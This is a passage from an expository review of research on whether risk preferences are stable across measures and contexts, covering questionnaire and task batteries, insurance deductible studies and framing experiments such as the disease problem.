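| Two propensity questions | 0.41 | 0.67 |
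| Two frequency questions | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Two tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Propensity question and task | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Propensity and frequency questions | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Frequency question and task | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main reason for the low agreement. If it were, pairs of reliable measures should agree much better than pairs of unreliable ones. But reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how strongly pairs correlated, compared with 11.2 percent for whether the two measures covered the same domain and 7.5 percent for whether they were of the same kind.

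Frequency questions, which ask how often people do risky things, are about as reliable as propensity questions, which ask how much they like risk. But answers to the two kinds of question barely correlate, even after correcting for measurement noise. People who say they like risk are not much more likely to drink, smoke or speed.

The argument is weaker for tasks, which were involved in only about a fifth of the averaged correlations. The corrected figure of 0.80 would mean that different tasks measure nearly the same thing and look inconsistent only because they are noisy. But the correction is very sensitive to the reliability estimate when reliability is low. Bagaïni and colleagues put the average reliability of tasks between 0.17 and 0.34. The corrected correlation would be 0.59 at the upper end and above 1, which is impossible, at the lower end.

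### A day of tests in Basel and Berlin

Giving the same people many different tasks is a more direct way to find out. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36. Each spent a day in a laboratory in Basel or Berlin and was scored on 39 measures: 22 of propensity, 8 of frequency and 9 from eight behavioural tasks. Most of the tasks paid real money. Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated the full set.

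The average correlation between tasks was only 0.08, compared with 0.20 between propensity measures and 0.18 between frequency measures. The correlation between tasks and propensity measures was 0.06. Frey and colleagues also ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each measure and averaged each person's ranks. For the tasks, the averages looked almost as they would have if the ranks had been random.

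Measurement noise explains little of this disagreement. The tasks had an average retest correlation of 0.46, so correcting for noise would raise their correlation with each other only from 0.08 to about 0.17. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, tasks and questionnaires still agreed poorly. Tasks in the long-running surveys agreed better, perhaps because they were more alike than the tasks in this battery.

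In *The risk elicitation puzzle*, Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) looked more closely at six of the tasks. In the balloon task, every participant was more cautious than someone who maximised expected value. In a card game, where players turn over cards for small gains until they stop or hit a loss, 79 percent took more risk than such a person would. Only 13 percent of participants were on the same side of this benchmark in all six tasks, compared with the 9 percent expected if people's results were shuffled at random.

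Pedroni and colleagues fitted prospect theory to three of the tasks to test whether people's choices vary because the tasks differ, while underlying traits such as loss aversion stay the same. The typical participant gave a loss about one and a half times the weight of an equal gain in two lottery tasks, but less than half the weight in the card game. Individuals' rankings on the theory's parameters also hardly carried over from one task to another. People seemed to use different strategies in different tasks, and only 17 percent of them fitted the same model of choice in all three.

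Participants earned a fixed fee and a bonus that started at 15 francs or 10 euros and could at most double or fall to zero. Frey and colleagues accept that these stakes may be too small to reveal people's real preferences, but they point out that the questionnaires, which paid nothing for any particular answer, gave more consistent results.

### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and intelligence researchers summarise this with a general factor, a single estimated score that contributes to results on many tests. Frey and colleagues looked for an equivalent in their 39 measures and called it R. Their model splits each score into a part due to R, a part due to more specific factors and a remainder that neither explains. The seven specific factors covered health, money, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and choices between lotteries.

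R and the specific factors together explained 31 percent of the variance in scores. R accounted for 61 percent of that, so it explained about 19 percent of the total variance and the specific factors about 12 percent. Comparable models of intelligence and mental illness explain 50 percent or more.

R contributed substantially to several of the propensity and frequency measures but little or nothing to the tasks. A stricter rule for including measures left only 13 of the 39, none of them tasks.

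R was also very stable, with a retest correlation of 0.85 over six months, though that is a short time and the group was small, at 109 people. Combining many measures averages out noise, so R was likely to be somewhat more stable than the single measures. Frey and colleagues reply that averaging can't produce stability unless there is something stable to measure, and note that the factor for lottery choices was not much more stable than the lottery tasks. That is a fair point, although R combined many more measures than that factor did.

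The mix of measures in the battery probably also influenced the result. More than half of the scores came from propensity questionnaires, some of which repeated nearly the same question for different domains. A factor extracted from such a set will mostly reflect what the questionnaires have in common. This could be a real trait, but it could also include people's general image of themselves as bold or careful.

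### The DOSPERT questionnaire

The battery included the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT), a questionnaire that Weber, Blais and Betz published in 2002 because they thought people's attitudes to risk differ between areas of life. The revised version has 30 items, six for each of five domains: ethical, financial, health and safety, recreational, and social. *Relating Domain-Specific Risk-Taking Behavior to Cognitive Functions in Older Adults* describes the usual format, in which people rate how likely they would be to do each thing, from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 7 ("extremely likely"). Health items include not wearing a seat belt, and one social item is speaking your mind about an unpopular issue at work. Researchers can also ask how risky each activity seems and how much benefit people expect from it, because differences in perceived risk may explain why someone is bold in one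 domain and careful in another.

In *Assessing a domain-specific risk-taking construct*, Shou and Olney (2020) combined results from 104 samples totaling 30,109 people. They looked at Cronbach's alpha, which estimates a scale's reliability from how closely its items correlate on a single occasion. They also averaged the correlations between domains reported in 28 publications.

| Domain | Alpha | With ethical | With financial | With health | With recreational |
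|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.73 | | | | |
| Financial | 0.78 | 0.34 | | | |
| Health | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | | |
| Recreational | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 | |
| Social | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The correlations between domains are all positive, so someone who is bold in one domain tends to be somewhat bolder in the others. But even after correction for noise, they range from about 0.25 between financial and social risks to about 0.65 between ethical and health risks, well below what a single attitude would produce.

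The questionnaire's alpha of 0.87 doesn't show that all 30 items measure one thing, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 30 items, an alpha of 0.87 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.18. The six recreational items have an alpha of 0.80, which requires an average correlation of about 0.40, so they have much more in common than the full set does.

Shou and Olney point out that nobody has clearly defined the five domains. Using illegal drugs counts as a health risk, but a person may avoid it because it is illegal. Taking an enjoyable job over a prestigious one counts as a social risk but also affects income. Overlaps like these may partly explain why ethical and health scores correlate so strongly. The social items were less consistent among students (0.64) than among other adults (0.71), perhaps because several of them concern work, which students have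 less experience of.

### One trait or several

Some researchers conclude from results like these that a general trait exists and that tasks measure it poorly. Others think there are several separate dispositions, which we group together because we use the word "risk" for all of them.

R is the main evidence for a general trait, but it comes almost entirely from self-reports. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues found evidence that involves people's choices. They gave people the DOSPERT questionnaire and a financial decision task. A general risk attitude, estimated from all the questionnaire's domains, predicted choices in the task better than attitudes to financial risk did. If risk dispositions in different domains were entirely separate, answers about health or recreation should not have improved a prediction about money.

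Tasks also appear to measure things other than risk preference. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, analysed two large data sets that measured risk preference in several ways. In questionnaires, people with better memory and number skills were consistently a little more tolerant of risk. In tasks, the relationship varied widely, depending partly on how each task laid out the choices. A person who struggles with the arithmetic can therefore look cautious in one task and bold in another without having any particular attitude to risk.

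However, people who take extreme risks often do so in only one area. *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* describes a study by Hanoch and colleagues in which extreme-sports enthusiasts took more recreational risks than other people but were not especially prone to health or financial risks. Smokers took more risks with their health but not in other domains. A strong general trait would have led both groups to take more risks in every domain.

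The most recent challenge comes from Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*. They asked 760 adults, most of them probably in Sweden, 19 questions about what they actually do, such as how much they gamble, how often they break traffic rules and how many illegal drugs they have tried. They also measured general risk preference, risk preference in six domains, impulsivity, sensation seeking (the pursuit of new and intense experiences) and several other characteristics. They compared all 65,536 possible combinations of these predictors.

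General risk preference predicted risk-taking when it was the only predictor, but not once other predictors were included. Impulsivity was the best predictor. People one standard deviation more impulsive than others took risks about a third of a standard deviation more often, all else being equal. Sensation seeking came next, followed by preferences for health and social risks. General risk preference also did not predict any of five narrower groups of behaviours, including health, social and economic ones.

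This is good evidence against relying on a general question such as "do you like taking risks?". It's weaker evidence against R, because seven of the 22 propensity scores in the Basel and Berlin battery came from questionnaires on impulsivity and sensation seeking. Asp and colleagues may have shown only that these questionnaires capture what R measures better than a direct question does. They acknowledge that impulsivity might also shape how people describe their risk preference, and their survey can't show which comes first. Some of their outcomes, such as missing deadlines and starting arguments, seem very close to impulsivity itself, although impulsivity also predicted health and economic risks. They recruited participants through friends, Facebook groups and posters, and two thirds were women.

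Another recent study supports the use of tasks. In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) ran a paid experiment with 658 adolescents and measured two attitudes that most tasks ignore. Prudence is a preference for facing an unavoidable extra risk when you are well off rather than badly off, and temperance is a preference for keeping separate risks apart. Both were strongly related to health, addictive behaviour and financial decisions. They show that leaving these attitudes out can give a misleading picture of how risk preferences relate to behaviour. So tasks may have predicted poorly partly because researchers used them to measure too few attitudes. But this doesn't explain why different tasks rank the same people so differently.

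The evidence best fits a weak general tendency alongside several specific ones, as Frey and colleagues also conclude. The general tendency seems to be real, since almost everything correlates positively and R barely changes over six months. But it accounts for about 19 percent of the variance in a typical score, which is too little to predict much about what one person will do in a particular situation. If a developer knows only that Dana is bold in general, the best guess about how she will insure her house is still close to the average.

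### What people can report about themselves

Economists often distrust questionnaires because people can say anything without consequences. Frey and colleagues argue that self-reports are informative, since people probably answer by recalling their everyday behaviour. In related research on impulsivity, a meta-analysis found that people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them, while tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1. Asp and colleagues cite studies in which self-reported smoking matched chemical traces in the body well, and self-reported drinking matched them moderately.

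Agreement between two questionnaires is less informative. Someone who wrongly thinks they are adventurous will say so on both, and will say so again six months later if they still believe it. Frequency questions are more concrete, but the answers also depend on opportunity, habit and addiction. The best check would be to compare what people say with records of what they did. Bagaïni and colleagues note that few studies have done this and suggest using hospital visits, share portfolios and arrest records.

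Even an honest and accurate self-report isn't enough for a proxy to know whether a person would take a particular gamble. Dana and Carlos may both rate their willingness to take risks at 6 out of 10 but mean different things by it. If thousands of other people have answered the same question, Dana's rating shows roughly where she stands among them, but not whether she would take a sure $140 over a coin flip for $100 or $200.

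## Choices with real stakes outside the laboratory

Insurance records avoid some of the problems with questionnaires. They show what people actually bought, and because every option has a price, they give some idea of how risk averse each person is, as well as how people rank against each other. Two large studies have used such records to test whether the same people are equally cautious in several markets.

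### What a deductible reveals

A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. Lower deductibles come with higher premiums.

Suppose Dana's home insurer offers deductibles of $1,000, $500 and $250, and she has a 5 percent chance of making a claim that year, for a loss of more than $1,000. Lowering the deductible from $1,000 to $500 adds $40 to her yearly premium and saves her an average of $25 on claims (5 percent of $500). Lowering it again to $250 adds another $30 and saves another $12.50 on average. Dana chooses the $500 deductible. She was willing to pay for the first reduction but not the second, so her risk aversion must lie between two limits.

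Turning those limits into numbers requires a utility curve. A common choice is u(y) = −e^(−ry)/r, where y is money and a higher r means more risk aversion. At the lower limit, the $1,000 and $500 deductibles are equally good:

0.05 × e^(1000r) + 0.95 = e^(40r) × (0.05 × e^(500r) + 0.95)

Solving for r gives a lower limit of about 0.0007, and the same calculation for the $250 deductible gives an upper limit of about 0.0025. These limits mean that a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing is worth between $246 and $418 to her.

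Now suppose that her car insurer offers deductibles of $1,000 and $500. The lower one costs $60 more and, with a 10 percent chance of a claim, would save her an average of $50 on claims. Dana keeps the $1,000 deductible. That puts r below about 0.0003 and makes the coin flip worth at least $466 to her. No value of r fits both choices, and Dana looks more risk averse about her house than about her car.

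Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, ran this kind of test on 702 households. Each had chosen deductibles for collision damage to a car, other damage to a car and damage to a home. The researchers estimated how often each household would claim and assumed that the household knew this rate. One level of risk aversion could explain all three choices for only 23 percent of households. The researchers calculated that 14 percent would have passed if households had picked their deductibles at random, as Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2018) note in a review, *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*. Many households, like Dana, were more cautious about the home than the car.

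Preferences look more stable under a more flexible model. In *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016) allowed households to overweight or underweight probabilities. If Dana treats a 5 percent chance as 8 percent and a 10 percent chance as 11, for example, a single r explains both of her deductibles. The study couldn't reject stable preferences for about five in six of the households whose choices the model could explain at all. But a more flexible model will fit more households whether or not their preferences are stable, and failing to reject stability doesn't establish it.

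### Six decisions at one company

In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues studied 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer, who made six decisions about their 2004 benefits. Five were about insurance: health, prescription drug, dental, and short-term and long-term disability insurance, the last two of which replace part of an employee's wages. The sixth was how much of their retirement contributions to put in the two safest funds.

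Within each type, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk the employee kept, so Einav and colleagues could rank them from riskiest to safest without estimating anyone's risk aversion. The table gives the correlations between employees' ranked choices.

| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.400 | | | | |
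| Dental | 0.242 | 0.275 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.226 | 0.210 | 0.179 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.180 | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.593 | |
| Retirement funds | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

Choices about the two kinds of disability insurance are the most strongly correlated, followed by choices about health and drug insurance. The ten correlations between insurance choices average 0.27, while the five that involve retirement funds average 0.04. If Amir has riskier cover than Dana in one type of insurance, the chance that he also does in another is roughly 59 percent. If we know only that he holds riskier retirement funds than she does, the chance that he has riskier cover in a given type of insurance is about 51 percent.

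Einav and colleagues also looked for employees whose six choices fit one level of risk aversion, much as in the deductible test. But for each type of decision, they scaled the costs that people seemed to expect up or down by the same factor for every employee. This lets everyone be more cautious about, say, dental bills than about investments, so the test is mainly about whether people who are more cautious than others in one decision are also more cautious in the rest. With the factors that fitted the most employees, about 30 percent were consistent across all six decisions.

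Without any adjustments, the share falls to 5 percent (the figure in the paper's text) or 8 percent (the figure in its results table). Adjusting only the retirement decision brings it back to 28 percent. Most of the inconsistency in level is therefore between insurance and investment.

### Beliefs about the odds

Dana's two deductibles would also be consistent with each other if she believed that her chances of a claim were 8 and 11 percent. As with the $60 policy earlier, we can't tell from her purchases alone whether she dislikes risk or expects more losses.

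Claims data help with part of this problem. In *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, Cohen and Einav used drivers' later claims to estimate how much their accident risk varied, and their deductibles to estimate how risk aversion varied alongside it. However, later claims show how risky a driver was, which may differ from the driver's own estimate of that risk when buying the policy.

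Sicker employees at Alcoa might have bought more of every kind of insurance, which would look like a general dislike of risk. Einav and colleagues therefore controlled for 11 measures of risk, including employees' later claims and a forecast of medical spending based on past diagnoses. In a version of the analysis that allows such controls, the average correlation fell only from 0.26 to 0.23, but the small correlations between retirement funds and disability insurance disappeared.

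*Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) proposes a method that uses people's choices from different menus of plans to separate risk from risk aversion. The method needs no claims data and doesn't assume that people's expectations are accurate. Another option, recommended in the 2018 review by Barseghyan and colleagues, is to ask customers for the percent chance that they will make a claim.

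The review also describes two studies that partly account for people's beliefs. In one, an online survey offered people deductibles modelled on real ones and told them the chance of a claim. They overweighted that chance even more than insurance customers appeared to, so mistaken beliefs probably don't fully explain people's caution. The other study followed a dealer in US government securities through 28 auctions and used the dealer's own forecasts. The dealer was about four times as risk averse in real bids as in hypothetical gambles, though this result comes from only one person.

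### Inertia and defaults

People often keep an old choice because changing it takes effort, or get the default by doing nothing, and either can look like a stable preference.

When Alcoa offered the same health plans in 2004 and 2005, employees' choices in the two years correlated at 0.85 to 0.9. Between 2003 and 2004, when the company replaced the plans and everyone had to choose again, the correlation was only 0.20. Einav and colleagues attribute the high figure to inertia. A proxy that had learned little more than that employees don't switch would therefore seem nearly perfect to a developer who tested it on two years of the same plans.

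Einav and colleagues used the 2004 decisions because the health, drug and dental plans were all new that year and the prices of disability insurance had changed. But the retirement funds were the same as before, and only about a quarter of employees changed how they divided their contributions during the year. The other employees' allocations were older decisions, which could have hidden a real link between investment and insurance choices.

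To check, they looked at 1,025 people who had joined within the previous two years and so had made all six decisions recently. For this group, the correlation between health insurance and retirement fund choices was 0.01, even lower than the 0.06 for everyone. They also removed the roughly 11 percent of employees whose insurance choices all matched the defaults, and the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28. This is reassuring, although someone who accepted the default in four types of insurance and chose actively in the fifth would have stayed in the sample.

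### Understanding the options

Some employees may have wanted safe investments but not known which funds were safe. If so, employees who understood the options better should have chosen more consistently, and some evidence suggests they did. The correlation between health insurance and retirement fund choices was 0.08 for employees who adjusted their portfolios during the year and 0.05 for those who didn't. It was also higher for older and better-paid employees.

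Einav and colleagues offer two explanations. These employees may have a more general attitude to risk, or they may make fewer mistakes in acting on their attitude. But even their correlations are below 0.1, so if confusion were hiding a strong link, it would have to be common among experienced investors too. The other analysis also gives the opposite result for pay. With the adjustments, one level of risk aversion could explain all six choices for 40 percent of the lowest-paid quarter of employees but only 21 percent of the highest-paid quarter.

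Some employees might also have had large savings outside the company, and so could reasonably have taken more risk in their retirement accounts. Einav and colleagues had data on home equity for about a third of the sample, and the correlations were similar at every level of housing wealth. They had no records of shares or savings held elsewhere.

Dillenberger and Lu object that such studies don't separate attitudes to risk from the value of the outcomes. Their objection probably matters less here than it would for holidays, because the options differ only in money.

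### How much agreement to expect

Einav and colleagues argue that the correlations understate how consistent people's choices are, because even perfectly stable preferences can produce a correlation well below 1. Suppose 100 employees each make two decisions. In one, the risky option is such a bad deal that only the boldest employee takes it. In the other, the safe option is so expensive that only the most cautious employee takes it. A single ordering from bold to cautious explains everyone's choices, yet the two decisions correlate at about 0.01.

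"How General Are Risk Preferences?" compares how well an employee's other five decisions predict each benefit choice with how well personal details such as age, sex and pay do. The other decisions explain about 23 percent of the variation in health plan choices, while personal details explain less than 4 percent. For retirement funds, personal details are the better predictor, explaining 4 percent of the variation compared with 0.4 percent for the other decisions.

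The correlation of 0.20 between the old and new health plans is slightly below the average correlation between different types of insurance. People were therefore about as consistent across types of insurance as they were within health insurance when the menu of plans changed. Einav and colleagues count this as evidence of a general attitude to risk. It could also mean that an employee's attitude to health costs is a poor guide to the next health plan they choose.

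The share of consistent employees also needs a benchmark. Across the five types of insurance, 38 percent of employees counted as consistent, but this includes the 26 percent who chose the safest option every time, and the adjustments can always make such people look consistent. Only the other 12 percent counted as consistent without always choosing the safest option. Employees who always chose it may be very risk averse, or they may just buy the fullest cover without thinking much about the odds.

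These results are fairly encouraging for an analyst who wants to rank people within insurance, because someone's other policies are much more informative than their age and income. They are discouraging for a proxy that has to choose a particular policy or fund for Dana, since the deductible study rejects a constant level of risk aversion and the Alcoa study mostly avoids assuming one. A developer could use other people's choices to estimate the adjustment for a new market, but even with that adjustment, about 70 percent of employees made at least one choice that didn't fit with the rest.

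### Larger stakes and risks that don't involve money

Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) studied households' choices of three insurance deductibles and two liability limits, which cap what an insurer pays if the customer harms someone else. How households ranked by risk aversion was stable across choices with similar stakes but not across choices with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

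Flood insurance combines a small-stakes decision and a large-stakes one in the same contract. In *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, Collier, Schwartz and colleagues studied more than 100,000 households that chose a deductible and a limit on the total payout. Over 94 percent chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles, and 77 percent insured their home for at least its replacement cost. Under expected utility theory, either choice requires extreme risk aversion. Because so many households chose alike, the records also contain little information about how households differ.

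All these choices were about money. In *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, Wölbert and Riedl (2013) looked at whether attitudes to monetary gambles extend to other parts of life. They asked 144 students in Maastricht to compare each of 20 lotteries with a list of sure amounts, and paid them for one randomly selected decision. They used the answers to estimate each student's risk aversion and probability weighting. Fifty-three of the students came back after 5 to 10 weeks.

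The results were much more stable than those of most behavioural tasks. The retest correlation was 0.77 for risk aversion and 0.73 for probability weighting. Certainty equivalents for single lotteries were less stable, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.68, so combining 20 of them seems to have removed a lot of noise.

Students who took more risk in the lotteries also said they took more risk with investments, with a correlation of about 0.3. Their lottery choices were more weakly linked to the risks they said they took in trusting strangers, and not linked to those they reported in driving, leisure and sport, or health. Wölbert and Riedl also measured patience, using choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Patience in these choices was related to how students said they saved and spent, but not to their general impulsiveness.

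The lottery measure was reliable, so noise in it can't explain why it didn't predict risk-taking on the road. But the driving and health results are self-ratings, not records of accidents or illness. In a sample of 144, researchers also can't distinguish a correlation below about 0.16 from chance, so they could have missed a weak link.

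## Experiments that change the description of a risky choice

Insurance records can't show whether a household that looks cautious about its home and bold about its car has a different attitude to risk in each case or different beliefs about the risks. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the outcomes and probabilities the same and changing only the wording. Under expected utility theory, people's choices should then stay the same.

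### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 students read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another of 155 read them described as deaths.

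| | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 200 people are saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Loss wording | 400 people die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do (78%) |

The two sure options have the same result, because if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. The two gambles are also equivalent. Yet most students in the first group avoided the gamble, while most in the second took it. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university staff and physicians.

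Prospect theory explains this by a change of reference point. When the programmes save people, the starting point is that all 600 die, and every survivor is a gain. When people die, the starting point is that everyone lives, and every death is a loss. In both directions, each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman later estimated, from choices about money, that a typical person values a gain of x at about x^0.88. On that scale, saving 200 people is worth 106, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so the sure option wins. Four hundred deaths count as −195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as −186, so the gamble wins. Loss aversion would multiply both of the negative figures by the same number, so it plays no part in the reversal. (The sums leave out decision weights, which can also affect the choice.)

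Besides presenting outcomes as gains or losses, a description can split a gamble into stages. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a 25 percent chance of $30 or a 20 percent chance of $45, and 42 percent chose the $30 gamble. Another group had the same overall odds in two stages. In the first stage, there was a 75 percent chance that the game would end with nothing. Otherwise the player would get either $30 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $45, and had to choose between them before the game began. In this group, 74 percent chose the $30. Participants seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain, even though one in ten was playing for real money.

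Events can also set a reference point. Tversky and Kahneman describe a racegoer who has lost $140 and sees a $10 bet on a long shot as a chance to break even. They cite evidence that long shots are most popular in the last race of the day.

### Risky-choice, attribute and goal framing

In 1998, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth sorted framing experiments into three kinds. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reviews the evidence on each. Risky-choice framing describes a sure option and a gamble in terms of gains or losses, as in the disease problem. Attribute framing describes one feature of something positively or negatively, as when minced beef is called 80 percent lean or 20 percent fat. Dana's answers about surgery are closest to attribute framing. Goal framing presents either the benefits of doing something or the drawbacks of not doing it, as in a message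 urging people to get screened for cancer.

Researchers usually report the size of these effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Goal framing has very small effects, about 0.1 in some meta-analyses. For attribute framing, Kühberger found only one meta-analysis, of 25 studies about food. Its average effect was 0.47, which combined an effect of 0.82 on attitudes with 0.05 on what people intended to do. Attribute framing effects shrink or disappear when people can try the product.

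Much of what is called framing research falls outside all three kinds because the descriptions it compares differ in content. One description might present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another as a burden on public spending, and readers may reasonably respond to the different arguments. In a count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, about 60 percent compared descriptions that differed in content, and only about 20 percent compared equivalent ones.

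### The size of the effect

Kühberger's first meta-analysis of risky-choice framing, from 1998, combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 people and found an average effect size (d) of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger extended it in 2018 and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only statistically significant results. Their corrected estimate was 0.52, higher than the 1998 average even though such corrections usually lower an estimate.

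Large replications that report every sample don't need the correction. The Many Labs project repeated the disease problem in 36 samples with 6,344 people and found a d of about 0.60. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) found a d of 0.69 among 88,181 people in 47 countries, though it varied considerably between countries. The researchers had predicted that the pandemic would strengthen the effect, but stressed people in their survey were only slightly more sensitive to the wording than others. Participants were recruited through social media, and nearly three quarters were women.

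A d of 0.6 is roughly the difference between 64 percent choosing the sure option with one wording and 36 percent with the other. The 1981 percentages correspond to a d of about 1.2, so the original effect was about twice as large as the effect in the replications. In a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used problems like this one, 63 percent chose the sure gain and 41 percent the sure loss. Moral judgments seem to shift by a similar amount. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments and found an average effect of 0.50 when different people read the two wordings.

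### From groups to individuals

We can't tell from the gap between two groups how many people the wording would sway. If the wording never pushes anyone in the unexpected direction, the 63 and 41 percent from the meta-analysis imply that 41 percent of people would always choose the sure option, 37 percent would always gamble, and 22 percent would switch. But we would see the same percentages if 59 percent switched in the expected direction, 37 percent in the opposite direction, and only 4 percent gave the same answer twice.

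Kühberger treats about a quarter of the 1981 students as unaffected by the wording, because about three quarters chose the more popular option in each group. This overstates the effect, since some of the students who chose the sure gain would have chosen the sure option with either wording. If the wording caused nobody to switch in the unexpected direction, half of the students would have made the same choice with either wording.

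In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck show that, under suitable assumptions, an economist can still learn about the preferences of people whom wording doesn't sway. If again nobody moves the wrong way, 78 people in every 100 choose consistently in the typical experiment, and 41 of those 78 prefer the sure option. The preferences of the other 22 remain unknown, and we can't assume that they match the rest, because people who are easily swayed may also differ in how much they mind risk.

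Researchers can give each person both wordings, but the results are hard to interpret. Suppose everyone has the same 63 percent chance of choosing the sure gain and, independently, a 41 percent chance of choosing the sure loss. Then 37 percent would switch in the expected direction and 15 percent in the opposite one, even though everyone is equally susceptible to the wording. To find people who are more susceptible than others, a researcher would need to give each person many pairs of questions. People may also notice that two questions match and repeat their answer to be consistent. That would hide an effect that occurs when they see only one wording, as they usually do outside experiments.

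One way round this is to use questions whose connection is hard to spot. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

The most common pair, which 73 percent chose, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Combined, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3 percent chose, gives a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When the researchers showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one. Most of the 73 percent would therefore very likely have changed their minds if they had seen the totals. A version with real payments gave similar results.

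Other researchers have told participants both that the sure option saves 200 people and that 400 die. Kühberger reports that participants then had no clear preference between the sure option and the gamble. This could be because they read both "saved" and "die" or because they saw both numbers.

There is little evidence that susceptibility to framing is a stable trait. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* lists several studies in which people who like to think things through were less susceptible, and several that found no such link. The studies measured susceptibility differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Kühberger finds small effects of age and of skill with numbers, and no convincing effect of personality. A test built from one or two pairs of questions would be very unreliable, so these weak results don't rule out a trait. But they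 give a developer no personal detail that would predict how much wording will affect Dana's choices.

### Does "200 saved" mean "at least 200"?

The two wordings are equivalent only if "200" means exactly 200. If a reader takes it to mean at least 200, the sure option in the gain wording could save from 200 to 600 people. If the same reader takes 400 deaths to mean at least 400, the sure option in the loss wording would save at most 200. It is then sensible to choose the sure option in the gain wording and reject it in the loss wording.

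*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes a test of this explanation. People first chose between programmes for 600 people at risk in a war zone, then explained how they had read the number in the sure option. Sixty-four percent had read it as "at least" that number, 30 percent as "exactly" and 6 percent as "at most". Wording affected choices only among those who had read it as "at least". When the options mentioned both the survivors and the dead, only 24 percent read the number as "at least", and wording did not affect choices.

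This is a serious objection, but the evidence for it has two weaknesses. People reported how they read the number after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. Those who read the number as exact were a minority of the sample, and an effect is easy to miss in a small group.

A more direct test is to put the word "exactly" into the options. When Mandel did this, 59 percent chose the sure option with the gain wording and 43 percent with the loss wording, compared with 58 and 26 percent without the word. The gap halved, but with about 38 people per group, the drop could have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment in *Exactly* (2013) with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the word included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had included "exactly" when he gave the problem to his classes for years.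 In the two most recent years, 63 percent of his students chose the sure option with the gain wording and 25 percent with the loss wording.

*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) is the largest test of complete descriptions. DeKay gave 1,697 American adults four problems each, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Each person saw the same kind of wording in all four problems, but different groups read different parts of each option. The table shows what each group read, using the numbers from the original disease problem.

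| What the options mention | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Usual version | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Sure option: "400 not saved" or "200 do not die"; gamble in full | 35.2% | 25.5% |
| Sure option as usual; gamble: only "2/3 chance none saved" or only "1/3 chance none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% |

Complete descriptions, which state both how many people are saved and how many are not, reduced the gap from about 24 percentage points to 10. Participants reading "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved" cannot explain the remaining 10 points, because 200 saved and 400 not saved account for all 600 people. Most earlier studies of complete descriptions had fewer than 100 participants, which may be why they found no effect.

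The lower rows show that the effect can reverse or grow to 71 points, depending on which half of an outcome is left out. DeKay's best-fitting explanation is that people respond to how good or bad each description sounds, and that "400 will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved". He added this version of the theory after planning the study and estimated one of its numbers from the data, though it also fitted two earlier samples well.

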